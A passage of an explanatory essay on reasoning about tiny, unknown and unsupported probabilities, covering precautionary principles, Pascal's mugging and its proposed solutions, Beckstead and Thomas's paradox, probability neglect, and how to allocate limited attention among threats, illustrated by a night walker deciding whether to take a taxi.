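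A society that wanted above all to avoid ruin should use the technology, although it is far from certain to be safe.

Taleb and colleagues have a partial answer. Life on Earth has survived about three billion years of natural changes, so they think the danger from leaving things alone is tiny. They also think new interventions often create the risks they are supposed to prevent, and would rather remove the source of a danger or contain it with barriers. When supporters of genetically modified crops warn of famine, Taleb and colleagues reply that hunger comes from bad policies, and that the American corn used for ethanol could feed two-thirds of a billion people. If there are safer ways to feed people, giving up the crops need not be disastrous.

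But nature's record is no guide to dangers that people have already created, and Taleb and colleagues themselves stress that global travel has made pandemics more dangerous. They also treat ruin as an infinite loss because it lasts forever, and an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. If both using a technology and refusing it could end in ruin, both have an infinite expected loss and the calculation cannot rank them, which is Sunstein's objection again. Ranking them requires comparing the total chance of ruin under each option, and that takes at least rough probabilities. The argument is still useful as a warning to add up small risks of ruin over all the times people expect to take them, rather than approving each one separately.

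### Prudent avoidance and the proactionary principle

In 1989 Granger Morgan, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a more modest rule for power lines. Some people feared that the electromagnetic fields around the lines damaged health, but nobody knew whether they did, or how badly. Under Morgan's rule, called prudent avoidance, utilities should look for ways to keep people out of the fields and adopt those that are sensible investments, given their cost and what scientists know.

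Sweden, Denmark, Norway, Australia and New Zealand adopted the rule, as did utility regulators in several American states. Colorado's regulators told utilities to reduce exposure where they could do so at "reasonable or modest cost". Utilities could, for example, route lines away from crowded areas, arrange the wires differently, use taller towers or bury the lines.

Prudent avoidance, like crossing the road to get away from a stranger, can be worthwhile even if the danger probably doesn't exist, because the burden is so small. It also doesn't require an exact safety limit that the evidence can't support. It is much less helpful when every effective precaution is burdensome, because whether a precaution is reasonable then depends on how likely the harm is.

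The philosopher Max More proposed an opposing principle, which he called the proactionary principle. More is a transhumanist, someone who wants people to use technology to overcome human limitations, and he regards the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and perhaps critical to humanity. His principle requires anyone who proposes a restriction to account for the losses it would cause, including benefits that people would never receive. Restrictions should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm, and those who propose them bear the burden of proof.

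The main argument for learning by trial and error is that nobody can foresee the most useful inventions or study their effects fully in advance. To predict everything a new organism might do in the wild, for example, a scientist would have to simulate the whole biosphere. Taleb and colleagues agree that progress has come from this kind of tinkering. The argument is good when mistakes are small enough to correct, but poor when the first serious mistake could leave no chance to recover.

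More's principle also has the same fault as the strong precautionary principle, but it favors the opposite side. When nobody can calculate the probability of an attack, nobody can prove that a restriction is proportionate to it. The side with the burden of proof will then usually lose, so the rule settles the dispute without any evidence about the danger.

### Counting both kinds of error

European industry groups have promoted a similar idea, the innovation principle, since 2013. They want EU institutions to assess and address the effect on innovation of any new policy they consider. Kaivanto argues that this is compatible with the precautionary principle as long as both are weak. Each then only requires regulators to consider the consequences of a particular mistake, which is allowing something harmful in the case of the precautionary principle and blocking something harmless in the case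 of the innovation principle. The strong versions conflict because each makes avoiding one of these mistakes too important to trade off against anything else.

Kaivanto combines the two costs using signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong a signal must be before someone acts on it. Regulators calculate a critical ratio:

critical ratio = (chance it is harmless ÷ chance it is harmful) × (cost of wrongly blocking it ÷ cost of wrongly allowing it)

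Regulators should block an innovation if the probability of seeing their evidence when an innovation is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it when an innovation is harmless, exceeds a critical ratio. This ratio is the odds, before considering the evidence, that the innovation is harmless, multiplied by the cost of wrongly blocking it and divided by the cost of wrongly allowing it. Suppose an innovation has a 1% prior chance of being harmful, wrongly blocking it would cost $1 billion, and wrongly allowing it would cost $990 billion. The critical ratio is 99 × 1/990, or 0.1. Regulators should then block it even if the evidence leans towards safety, unless that evidence is at least ten times as likely to come from a harmless innovation as from a harmful one.

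When the ratio is extremely low, no evidence that scientists can currently produce would justify waiting, so regulators should block the innovation at once. They should allow it at once when the ratio is extremely high. In between, Kaivanto recommends that they wait and monitor. The model may also explain why people who distrust the science disagree so strongly. If they think the evidence is worthless, they rely only on their own estimates of the costs and probabilities, and each group reaches a different, firm conclusion.

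This shows that the two weak principles can fit into one calculation, but it doesn't supply the numbers. If the chance of harm in the example could be anything from one in a million to one in ten, the critical ratio could range from about 1,000 to about 0.009. Regulators who assumed the lowest chance would need overwhelming evidence of danger to block the innovation, while those who assumed the highest would need overwhelming evidence of safety to allow it.

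As a practical measure, Kaivanto suggests the regulatory sandbox, a trial in which a firm tests a product under supervision, for a limited time and on a limited scale. The limits reduce the harm from wrongly allowing the product, so regulators can learn more before they decide. The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one sandbox for AI. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes can work for particular uses of general-purpose AI models, but not for the models themselves.

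## Threats so extravagant that no evidence excludes them

If a harm is large enough, almost any precaution against it can look worthwhile, and someone who wants money can exploit this. Suppose the stranger catches up with the walker, says that he is a wizard, and demands $20. If he doesn't get it, he will do harm as bad as losing a quintillion dollars (10^18). The walker is almost sure that he is lying, and puts the chance that he could and would carry out the threat at one in 10 quadrillion (10^16). Then

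expected loss from refusing = 1/10^16 × $10^18 = $100

This is five times what he is asking for. If the walker decides that the probability is closer to one in 10^20, the stranger can threaten harm worth $10^22, and the expected loss is $100 again. Unless the walker is completely certain that the threat is false, the stranger can always name a harm large enough to make the expected loss exceed his demand. Gardiner's condition that a danger must be realistic would exclude the stranger's threat, but it doesn't explain why people may ignore it, and Price's "Big bang, low bar" sets no limit on how low the bar can go.

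### Pascal's mugging

The puzzle comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post by the artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternity in heaven outweighs any finite loss. Yudkowsky's mugger asks for five dollars and says that if he is refused he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

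The arrows are a mathematician's shorthand for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. Even 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the mugger's number, is a tower of powers (3^3^3 and so on) with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and it has more digits than there are atoms in the known universe.

Yudkowsky was interested in how this affects a common way of assigning probabilities before seeing any evidence, Occam's razor, which treats simpler hypotheses as more probable. One formal version treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. But a short program can describe an enormous number. If adding an arrow takes 10 more bits, the probability falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the number of victims grows from 7.6 trillion to a number too large to write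 out. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow such a formula would hand over the money, although a person would laugh at the threat. He would not have paid either, but admitted that he had no satisfactory reason for refusing.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise, which made the arithmetic easier to follow. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay the contents many times over. Pascal thinks there may be a one in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times his 10 livres, but a much lower chance of getting back 20,000 livres. The mugger then says that he has magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them, and will use them to keep any promise he makes, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair exchange. The mugger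 promises 1,000 quadrillion, so Pascal hands over the wallet, giving up one happy day for an expected 100.

Pascal seems to go wrong by giving the same credence to every promise, however extravagant. He had just said that larger promises were less credible, and Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, noticed that the mugger never objects to this point.

### Lower credence for larger claims

Pascal could have gone on lowering his credence as the offer rose. This works only if it falls at least as fast as the stakes grow. Suppose the walker's credence that the wizard can kill one person is one in a million, and that it falls in proportion to the number of victims, N:

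expected deaths = N × 1/(1,000,000 × N) = one in a million

The wizard now gains nothing by naming a larger number. If a life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $10, so the walker should keep the $20. But if the credence fell only with the square root of N, a threat to a trillion people would mean one expected death, and paying the $20 would be worth it.

According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Robin Hanson first suggested a penalty of this kind in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. One argument for it is that in a world with N people, very few can control what happens to all the others, so anyone's chance of doing so is roughly one in N. It also matters that the number comes from the mugger. One reader of the post pointed out that when nobody can check or even imagine a figure, its size is not evidence of anything, because a liar can say a large number as easily as a small one.

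The penalty becomes a problem when someone has good evidence for an enormous claim. An astronomer who finds an asteroid heading for Earth may be able to save 8 billion people. A starting probability of one in 8 billion is low, but observations from several telescopes could overcome it. If 3↑↑↑↑3 lives were at stake, no evidence that a person could take in would be enough, because a hallucination would always be more likely. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might count against such claims even when they are probable enough to take seriously. In his original post, he had considered a related penalty on hypotheses that require a great deal of computation, and asked whether it would mean believing that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop.

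### A limit on how bad things can be

Another reply is that there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be. It goes back to a gambling puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli raised in 1713. In the modern version, someone flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that is the first flip, $4 if it is the second, $8 if it is the third, and so on. Each possible flip adds $1 to the expected winnings (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8), so the total is infinite, although three-quarters of players win $4 or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports that the mathematician Cramér replied in 1728 that a sensible person gets no more use from 20 million coins than from 10 million. If the value of the prizes has an upper limit, the expected value of the game is finite.

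The same reasoning gives the walker grounds to refuse the wizard. If nothing could be worse than losing $100 trillion, a one in 10 quadrillion chance of the worst possible harm is an expected loss of one cent. This works only if the limit is low enough. With the same chance, a limit above $200 quadrillion could make the expected loss more than the $20 the wizard demands.

A limit on how much an outcome can matter is plausible for money but much less so for deaths or suffering. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that extra years of bad life become less bad as they add up. A limit would also justify some reckless gambles. Suppose a billion deaths were close to the limit, and a government had to choose between a billion deaths for certain and a coin toss between no deaths and a trillion. A trillion deaths would count as barely worse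 than a billion, so the limit would imply that the government should toss the coin.

### Threats that cancel out

Several of Yudkowsky's readers asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely. The wizard might instead kill everyone because the walker paid, for example as a punishment for giving in. If that is exactly as likely as the wizard carrying out his threat, the two possibilities cancel out and paying only costs the walker $20.

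The argument works only if the chances balance exactly. One reader replied that people do what they say more often than chance would predict. Others doubted whether this applies to someone who claims not to be an ordinary person and has an obvious motive for lying. But even a tiny difference is enough for the mugger. Suppose the chance that he will kill if the walker refuses is one in 10 quadrillion, and the chance that he will kill if the walker pays is lower by one part in a million. The difference is one in 10^22, so a threat of harm worth $10^24 brings the expected benefit of paying back to $100. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* makes the same point about infinite values, calling it "suspiciously convenient" if the chances balanced perfectly in every case.

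The walker might instead adopt a policy of never paying blackmailers, since anyone who pays one wizard can expect to meet more. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that this policy deals with Yudkowsky's threat but not with Bostrom's promise, because there the mugger is offering a trade.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest reply is that some probabilities are too small to bother with. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, Smith (2014) argued that rationality does not require people to consider outcomes with arbitrarily low probabilities. Bradley Monton defended a similar view in 2019 and called it Nicolausian discounting, after Bernoulli.

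Suppose the walker ignores anything less likely than one in a million. The wizard goes away with nothing, but the walker may also ignore dangers that matter. Imagine 1,000 independent threats along the route, each with a one in 10,000,000 chance of doing $200,000 of harm. Each is well below the cutoff. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000 = about 1 in 10,000

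This is a hundred times the cutoff, and about the level at which the $20 taxi is worth taking. A walker who dismisses the threats one by one ignores a total expected loss of $20.

The same problem can arise with one threat instead of 1,000. The survey estimate was one attack per 80,000 walks at night. If a walk takes ten minutes, the average chance of an attack beginning in any given second is one in 48 million. A walker who has to take the attack seriously as a single event can therefore ignore it completely by considering each second separately.

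Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version of the rule, which they call tail discounting. The walker ignores an outcome, except to break ties, only if the total probability of outcomes at least that bad is below the cutoff. The rule treats extremely good outcomes the same way. The 1,000 threats now count together, and so do the 600 seconds. But the walker can still go wrong by making one decision at a time. If the threats come on 1,000 different nights, each night's danger is below the cutoff, so the walker ignores all of them.

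Wherever the cutoff is, it also gives too much weight to small differences in probability. If it is one in 100,000, the walker disregards any harm with a slightly lower probability, but a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a sufficiently large harm is still worse than any certain loss. A slightly more believable mugger can therefore take everything the walker owns. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that below the cutoff, people become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one at the same risk. An engineer who applied the rule would see no reason to prefer a reactor with a one in a billion chance of meltdown to one with a one in 10 million chance. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the rule leads either to verdicts like paying the mugger or to circular preferences, and that letting the cutoff vary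 with the context doesn't help.

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to get the benefits of a cutoff without having one, by relying on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. By itself this settles few choices. Tarsney shows that it settles many more when people are sufficiently uncertain how good the rest of the world is. They then usually have to choose the option with the higher expected value, unless its advantage comes from a sufficiently small probability of an extreme payoff. On this view the walker may refuse to pay the wizard, but paying him isn't necessarily a mistake.

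### Beckstead and Thomas's paradox

All of these replies have awkward consequences, and Beckstead and Thomas prove that any reply must. In their example, a person on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, and otherwise nothing. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999^2, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with a probability below one in 10^21, and dies that night.

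Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such prospects must have at least one of these properties:

- **Timidity.** However strictly one defines "close together", there is some finite payoff x, and some positive probabilities p and q that are close together, with p higher than q, such that getting x with probability p is no worse than getting y with probability q, for every finite payoff y, however large.
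- **Recklessness.** For any finite payoff x, however good, and any positive probability p, however tiny, there is a finite payoff y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for certain.
- **Non-transitivity.** There are prospects A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof starts with a payoff that is certain. If timidity is false, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight decrease in its probability, so there is a better prospect with a larger payoff and a slightly lower probability, then a better one than that, and so on. A finite number of steps brings the probability as close to zero as one likes. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the certain payoff, which is recklessness.

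A similar argument applies to harms. Losing $20 for certain seems less bad than losing $200 with a probability of 0.999, which seems less bad than losing $2,000 with a probability of 0.999^2. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a minute chance of an immense loss is worse than losing $20, so the walker should pay to avoid it. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls this view "fanaticism", whether it concerns harms or benefits. A walker who refuses to pay on principle has to say which step is wrong or deny that the steps together imply the conclusion.

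Timidity makes our choices depend on things we cannot affect. Suppose we can save either n lives with probability p + q or n + N lives with probability p, where N is a trillion times n and q is less than a trillionth of p. On a timid theory, there will be some case like this in which the larger rescue is not better. Now suppose that, with probability p, n of those people live in a distant galaxy and someone there will save them whatever we do. We then add either n lives with probability q or N lives with probability p. The larger rescue saves a trillion times as many people and is over a trillion times as likely to work, but on a timid theory it is still not better.

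If the prizes in a gamble like Bernoulli's are in units of value rather than money, recklessness implies that the gamble is better than any finite prize, and therefore better than every result it could have. A reckless person would also give up any finite good for the slightest chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that could build a utopia but uses nearly all its resources to search for a source of infinite value, because it can never be certain that there isn't one.

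People who are unsure which theory is right may be unable to stay neutral. If they combine the theories by expected utility, weighting each as it deserves, and one of them puts no limit on value, the combination has no limit either, so even a little credence in a reckless theory makes them reckless. Beckstead and Thomas think this may count against that way of handling moral uncertainty rather than in favour of recklessness. They are not inclined to give up transitivity, but accept that their argument makes doing so more attractive.

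### Tiny, unknown and unsupported probabilities

The paradox concerns probabilities that people can state, but the walker usually can't state one. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) objected that people had begun to call any argument with a low probability and huge stakes a Pascal's mugging. Critics of concern about AI similarly compare that concern to Pascal's wager. This usage confuses three things.

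Sometimes people know that a probability is tiny. If a lottery sells 100 million tickets and draws one, each ticket has a one in 100 million chance. A harm of $200,000 at those odds is an expected loss of a fifth of a cent, so only an extremely cheap precaution is worth taking. Few real dangers have such well-founded odds because, as Ord and colleagues argued, the chance of a mistake in the calculation soon outweighs the calculated risk. People can also have fairly good reasons for a tiny estimate when the stakes are vast. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks for a free pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the minute but realistic chance that an everyday action will affect it. Calling him a mugger doesn't answer his argument, and Beckstead and Thomas's paradox fully applies to it.

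An unknown probability is different because it isn't necessarily small. In the unfamiliar city, the chance of attack could have been one in a million or one in 1,000, and better records could have narrowed the range.

The wizard's claim has nothing in its favour except the size of its stakes. If he had threatened to give one person a headache by magic, nobody would think of paying him, yet the evidence for his powers would be the same. The walker has no evidence behind the figure of one in 10 quadrillion, and gives it only to be polite about a claim that he or she has no reason to believe. If an attack on the street would do $200 of harm instead of $200,000, the taxi would no longer be worth $20, but the walker would still have evidence of danger from the recorded attacks and from the stranger crossing the road twice.

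The probability that the stranger on the street will attack is therefore unknown, and the walker can take him seriously while still refusing to pay the wizard. If the stranger pulls out a knife and asks for $20, the walker can't calculate the chance that he will use it. But the walker should pay if that chance is above one in 10,000 and handing over the money would prevent an attack.

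## Dividing limited attention among possible threats

A walker who ignores the wizard still has plenty of real dangers to think about. On the way home they might be hit by a car, slip on ice, or disturb a burglar when they open the front door. People can use the break-even method on any one of these, but nobody has time to use it on everything that could go wrong. They therefore have to choose which threats to examine before they know how likely any of them is.

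### Frightening descriptions

Some threats get attention because they are unpleasant to imagine. Rottenstreich and Hsee argued in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001) that people respond less to probabilities when an outcome arouses strong feelings. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment on harms in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010). Each participant imagined a study that carried a 1% or 99% chance of either a painful but harmless electric shock or a $20 penalty, and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part.

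The median offer to avoid the shock was $7 when its chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. The shock was 99 times as likely, but the median offer was only 1.43 times as high. For the $20 penalty, the median offer was 18 times as high at 99% as at 1%. Someone who cares only about expected loss and offers $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock must think it as bad as losing $700, and should then offer $693 to avoid a 99% chance.

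Sunstein and Zeckhauser call this probability neglect. They asked law students in Chicago and at Harvard how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. At both schools, students who read a plain description made a median offer of $100 to remove a risk of one in 100,000 and $25 to remove a risk of one in a million. Other students, who read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful", made a median offer of $100 for the larger risk and $200 for the smaller one. The groups were very small (one at Harvard had 13 students), so the higher offer for the smaller risk may well be due to chance.

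Later studies give more reason for caution. Rottenstreich and Hsee had also asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but when the chance of getting it was only 1%, 70% did. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a slight difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat any of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), people chose between lotteries that could give them real electric shocks, and weighted the probabilities much as people in earlier studies had weighted those of losing money.

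The evidence that strong feelings make people neglect probabilities is therefore fairly weak. Much better evidence supports the more modest claim that people who read about an unlikely harm tend to give it more weight than its probability deserves, even when the harm is only a loss of money. This tendency is part of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles.

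### Safe experience

People who learn about a danger from their own lives tend to make the opposite mistake. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) had 100 students choose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons, one for each gamble, and could press them as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing.

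In one of the six problems, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who pressed the buttons. The pattern was the same for rare gains. Offered a 2.5% chance of 32 points or a 25% chance of 3, 64% of the readers chose the 2.5% chance, compared with 12% of the button-pressers.

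The button-pressers stopped early, after a median of 15 presses, or about seven per gamble. Someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that comes up 10% of the time (0.9^7 = 0.48). Across the six problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict.

Street attacks are far rarer than anything in the experiment, so a person could easily walk down a dangerous street 1,000 times without being attacked and come to think of it as harmless.

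Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, discuss Fox and Hadar's objection that people may weigh what they have seen correctly but have seen too little. The distinction matters for theories of choice, but in either case a walker who has never met an attacker will pay too little attention to attacks. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, report that the difference between reading and sampling has appeared in many experiments. It averaged 18.7 percentage points when people chose between a safe option and a risky one, but only 7 when both options were risky.

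Hertwig and Wulff also give an example from outside the laboratory. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020. A journalist who woke up in a Seoul hotel to news of a missile launch found the other guests calmly eating breakfast. Yet South Korea responded to Covid-19 sooner and more forcefully than most countries. Many observers attributed this to its experience in 2015, when the authorities badly mishandled an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease.

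### What misplaced attention costs

Too much attention to one danger can lead people into a greater one. Many Americans avoided flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and some drove instead, although driving is much more dangerous. In 2006 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the 12 months after the attacks with those of earlier years and estimated that about 1,500 people had died on the road because they avoided flying. That is about six times the 246 passengers and crew who died on the hijacked planes.

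In 2009 the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon produced a different estimate. After allowing for weather, road conditions and existing trends, they concluded that the attacks might account for as many as 2,300 road deaths. In the same year, Jenny Su and colleagues found that impaired driving and road deaths had increased in the region around the attacks, and suggested that stress was part of the cause. If they are right, some of the extra deaths were unrelated to people avoiding planes. Researchers can't tell from crash statistics why each person who died was driving.

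Schneier (2009), in *The Cost of Fearing Strangers*, advised against worrying about anything in the news, because news is by definition "something that almost never happens". This is reasonable advice about murders by strangers, which are rare and strike one person at a time, so any particular person is unlikely to be a victim. One of his readers pointed out that pandemics, wars and financial crises are also news, and that people had good reason to worry about influenza in 1918. These events are rare too, but they affect whole populations and may well affect any particular person.

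Attention to a threat can also do harm without leading to a bad decision. In a post called *Most people should probably feel safe most of the time*, Kaj Sotala compares a person's sense of danger with the readiness levels of American army units. At the highest level, the soldiers sit in their vehicles with the engines running. At the lowest, most of them can rest or do other work, and the unit needs up to an hour to get moving. Commanders don't keep every unit at the highest level, even though an emergency is always possible, because doing so uses up fuel and exhausts the soldiers. Sotala argues that constantly feeling unsafe similarly deprives people of rest and concentration. He calculates that someone with a 1% chance of attack each day would have a 97% chance of at least one attack within a year, and few of his readers live anywhere so dangerous. Even at one in 5,000 a night, the top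 of the walker's range, the chance of at least one attack over 250 nights is about 5%.

But some fear is useful. The criminologists Jonathan Jackson and Emily Gray reported in 2010 on a survey of Londoners in which about a quarter of those who worried about crime seemed to benefit from worrying. They took precautions that made them feel safer, and neither the worry nor the precautions made their lives worse. The survey measured how these people felt, not whether they suffered fewer crimes. It suggests that worry is most likely to help when it leads to a definite action that the person can then stop thinking about.

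### Threats that somebody happens to name

Suppose a friend phones the walker and asks, "What if the man behind you has just escaped from prison?" The friend doesn't know of any escape, but the walker will probably spend the rest of the journey thinking about escaped prisoners.

Yudkowsky called this mistake privileging the hypothesis. In his example from 2009, detectives in a city of a million people have no clues about a murder, and one of them suggests considering a particular resident because he could have done it, though so could almost anyone else. Most of the work in solving the murder is narrowing a million suspects to a few, and the detective has skipped that step. Suppose the police then learn that the murderer owned a kind of knife that one person in 100 owns, and that the named man has one. The chance that he is guilty rises from one in a million to only about one in 10,000, because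 about 10,000 other people own the same kind. Anyone who has been thinking about him all week will find the knife far more incriminating than that.

Hertwig and Wulff describe two findings that help explain this. When people imagine an event, such as committing an armed robbery and getting arrested, they judge it more likely. They also become more confident of a claim when they hear it repeatedly, whether or not it is true. Reassurance may not help much. According to Sunstein and Zeckhauser, people grow more concerned about an unlikely risk when they discuss it, even if most of the discussion is credible assurances that the danger is tiny.

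A threat that someone else brings up can still deserve the walker's attention. If the friend had just heard a police warning about an escape nearby, the call would be evidence of an escape, because the friend would have been much less likely to make it if nobody had escaped. The walker can ask whether the other person would have been just as likely to mention the threat if it weren't real. If so, the threat deserves no more attention than it did before.

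### Rational inattention

It may be reasonable for people never to think about a threat. Christopher Sims developed the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people can take in only limited information and sensibly direct their attention where it does the most good. Bartosz Maćkowiak and Mirko Wiederholt applied it to rare events in *Lack of Preparation for Rare Events* (2018). In their model, people plan for different situations but can't think carefully about all of them. They prepare well for common situations and badly for rare ones, because a plan for a rare event will probably never be used.

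A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose the walker has three minutes to plan the journey, and each minute spent on a situation cuts the cost of handling it badly to a quarter. Then

expected cost of mistakes in a situation = p × M × (1/4)^t

where p is the probability of the situation, M is the cost of being completely unprepared for it, and t is the number of minutes spent on it. For an ordinary walk, p is almost 1 and M is $1, the cost of getting wet or taking a slow route. For an attack, p is one in 20,000 and M is $5,000, the difference it would make to know where the nearest open shop is. Without any planning, the expected cost of mistakes is $1 for the ordinary walk and 25 cents for an attack.

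The walker does best by spending two minutes thinking about the ordinary walk and one thinking about an attack, which reduces the expected cost of each to 6.25 cents. If the chance of attack is one in a million, an attack costs an unprepared walker half a cent on average, and the walker should spend all three minutes on the ordinary walk. In this example, thinking about an attack is worthwhile only if its probability is above one in 320,000.

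A person caught unprepared by a rare event may therefore have planned sensibly. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt also asked when society would be better off if people thought more carefully about rare events. One reason it might be better off is that people often bear only part of the loss. If taxpayers will cover some of a bank's losses in a crisis, its managers have less reason to prepare for one.

The model is hard to apply to the walker because it assumes the probabilities are known. Someone who has never looked into a threat can't tell whether its probability is one in 20,000 or one in a million, or therefore whether it deserves a minute of thought or none. So a little attention has to go to finding out which threats deserve more.

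### What a look back is worth

The walker can look back at the stranger before deciding about the taxi. Suppose that, after looking, the walker would judge 90% of attackers suspicious, and also 5% of harmless people. With these invented figures, one can calculate the value of information, which is how much looking before choosing improves a decision on average.

Start with a chance of attack of one in 20,000. Without looking, the walker should go on foot, because the expected loss is $10 and the taxi costs $20. With a look, the calculation is

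chance that the look flags the stranger = 0.9 × 1/20,000 + 0.05 × 19,999/20,000 = about 5%

chance that a flagged stranger is an attacker = (0.9 × 1/20,000) ÷ 5% = about 1 in 1,100

This is well above the break-even probability of one in 10,000, so the walker should take the taxi if the stranger looks suspicious. Otherwise, the chance of attack falls to about one in 190,000, and the walker should go on foot. Taking the taxi on 5% of nights costs an average of $1 a night. The walker will still fail to spot one attacker in ten, which adds an expected loss of $1. The total is $2 a night, compared with $10 for always walking without looking, so the walker should be willing to pay up to $8 to look.

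The same look can be worth nothing at other probabilities, as the table shows.

| Chance of attack before looking | Best choice without looking | Chance if the look flags the stranger | Chance if it does not | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Walk | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 9.5 million | $0 |
| 1 in 20,000 | Walk | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 190,000 | $8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Either | 1 in 560 | 1 in 95,000 | $17 |
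| 1 in 5,000 | Taxi | 1 in 280 | 1 in 47,500 | $15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Taxi | 1 in 57 | 1 in 9,500 | $0 |

Looking at a stranger is useful only when some possible result would move the probability of an attack across the break-even point. With this look, the starting probability must be between about one in 180,000 and one in 1,050. At one in a million, even a flagged stranger is too unlikely to attack to justify the fare, while at one in 1,000, even a stranger who looks harmless is slightly too dangerous. In both cases the walker learns something but would make the same choice without looking.

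Looking back helps with the choice that the break-even method left open. The walker's evidence was consistent with any probability from one in 250,000 to one in 5,000, so always walking has an expected cost of between 80 cents and $40, while always taking the taxi costs $20. Looking back and taking the taxi only after a flag has an expected cost of between $1.08 and $5. At the lowest probability, walking without looking would be better by only 28 cents, so the walker no longer needs to know which probability in the range is right.

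The result depends on how well the walker can tell attackers from other people by looking. If the walker flagged half of all harmless strangers instead of 5%, a flag would raise the chance only from one in 20,000 to one in 11,000, and looking would be worth nothing. The calculation also leaves out any harm to people the walker wrongly suspects.

### Spending attention well

Because looking back costs so little, it makes sense to do that first and use more expensive checks only when the look flags someone. Suppose looking back costs 5 cents' worth of time, while waiting in a shop costs $3 and shows for certain whether the stranger means harm. At a probability of one in 20,000, waiting every night costs slightly more than $3. Looking back and taking a taxi after every flag costs $2.05, including the expected loss from attackers the look misses. Looking back and waiting in the shop only after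 a flag costs about $1.20, because the walker waits on one night in 20 and almost never pays for a taxi.

Some precautions also save attention because they work against many threats at once. The 1,000 tiny threats had a combined expected loss of $20, but none of them alone would justify a precaution costing 50 cents, or even a minute of thought. If carrying a charged phone would reduce the expected loss from each by a twentieth, it would be worth $1. The walker can charge the phone without examining any of the threats, and it may help with dangers nobody has listed.

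For threats that can't be dealt with in either way, the walker can decide in advance what would count as a warning sign, and think about something else until it appears. The break-even probability determines how strong the sign has to be. If the chance of attack is one in 20,000, a sign must be at least twice as common among attackers as among harmless strangers to justify the taxi. At one in 250,000, it must be at least 25 times as common. Suppose one attacker in five would twice cross the road at the same moment as the walker, but only one harmless stranger in 200 would. This sign is 40 times as common among attackers, so it justifies the taxi at either probability.

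Choosing the sign before setting out helps because fear changes what people notice. Sotala quotes the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby on what happens when someone alone at night fears that a stalker is nearby. The person hears creaks and rustling that would normally pass unnoticed, and needs less evidence before reacting. Like a sensitive smoke detector, this catches more real dangers but also produces more false alarms. Someone who is already frightened will find it hard to judge whether a noise means anything. Choosing the sign calmly beforehand also guards against the opposite error of ignoring a real warning, which someone who has walked safely for years might otherwise explain away.

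### Writing catastrophes and pricing them

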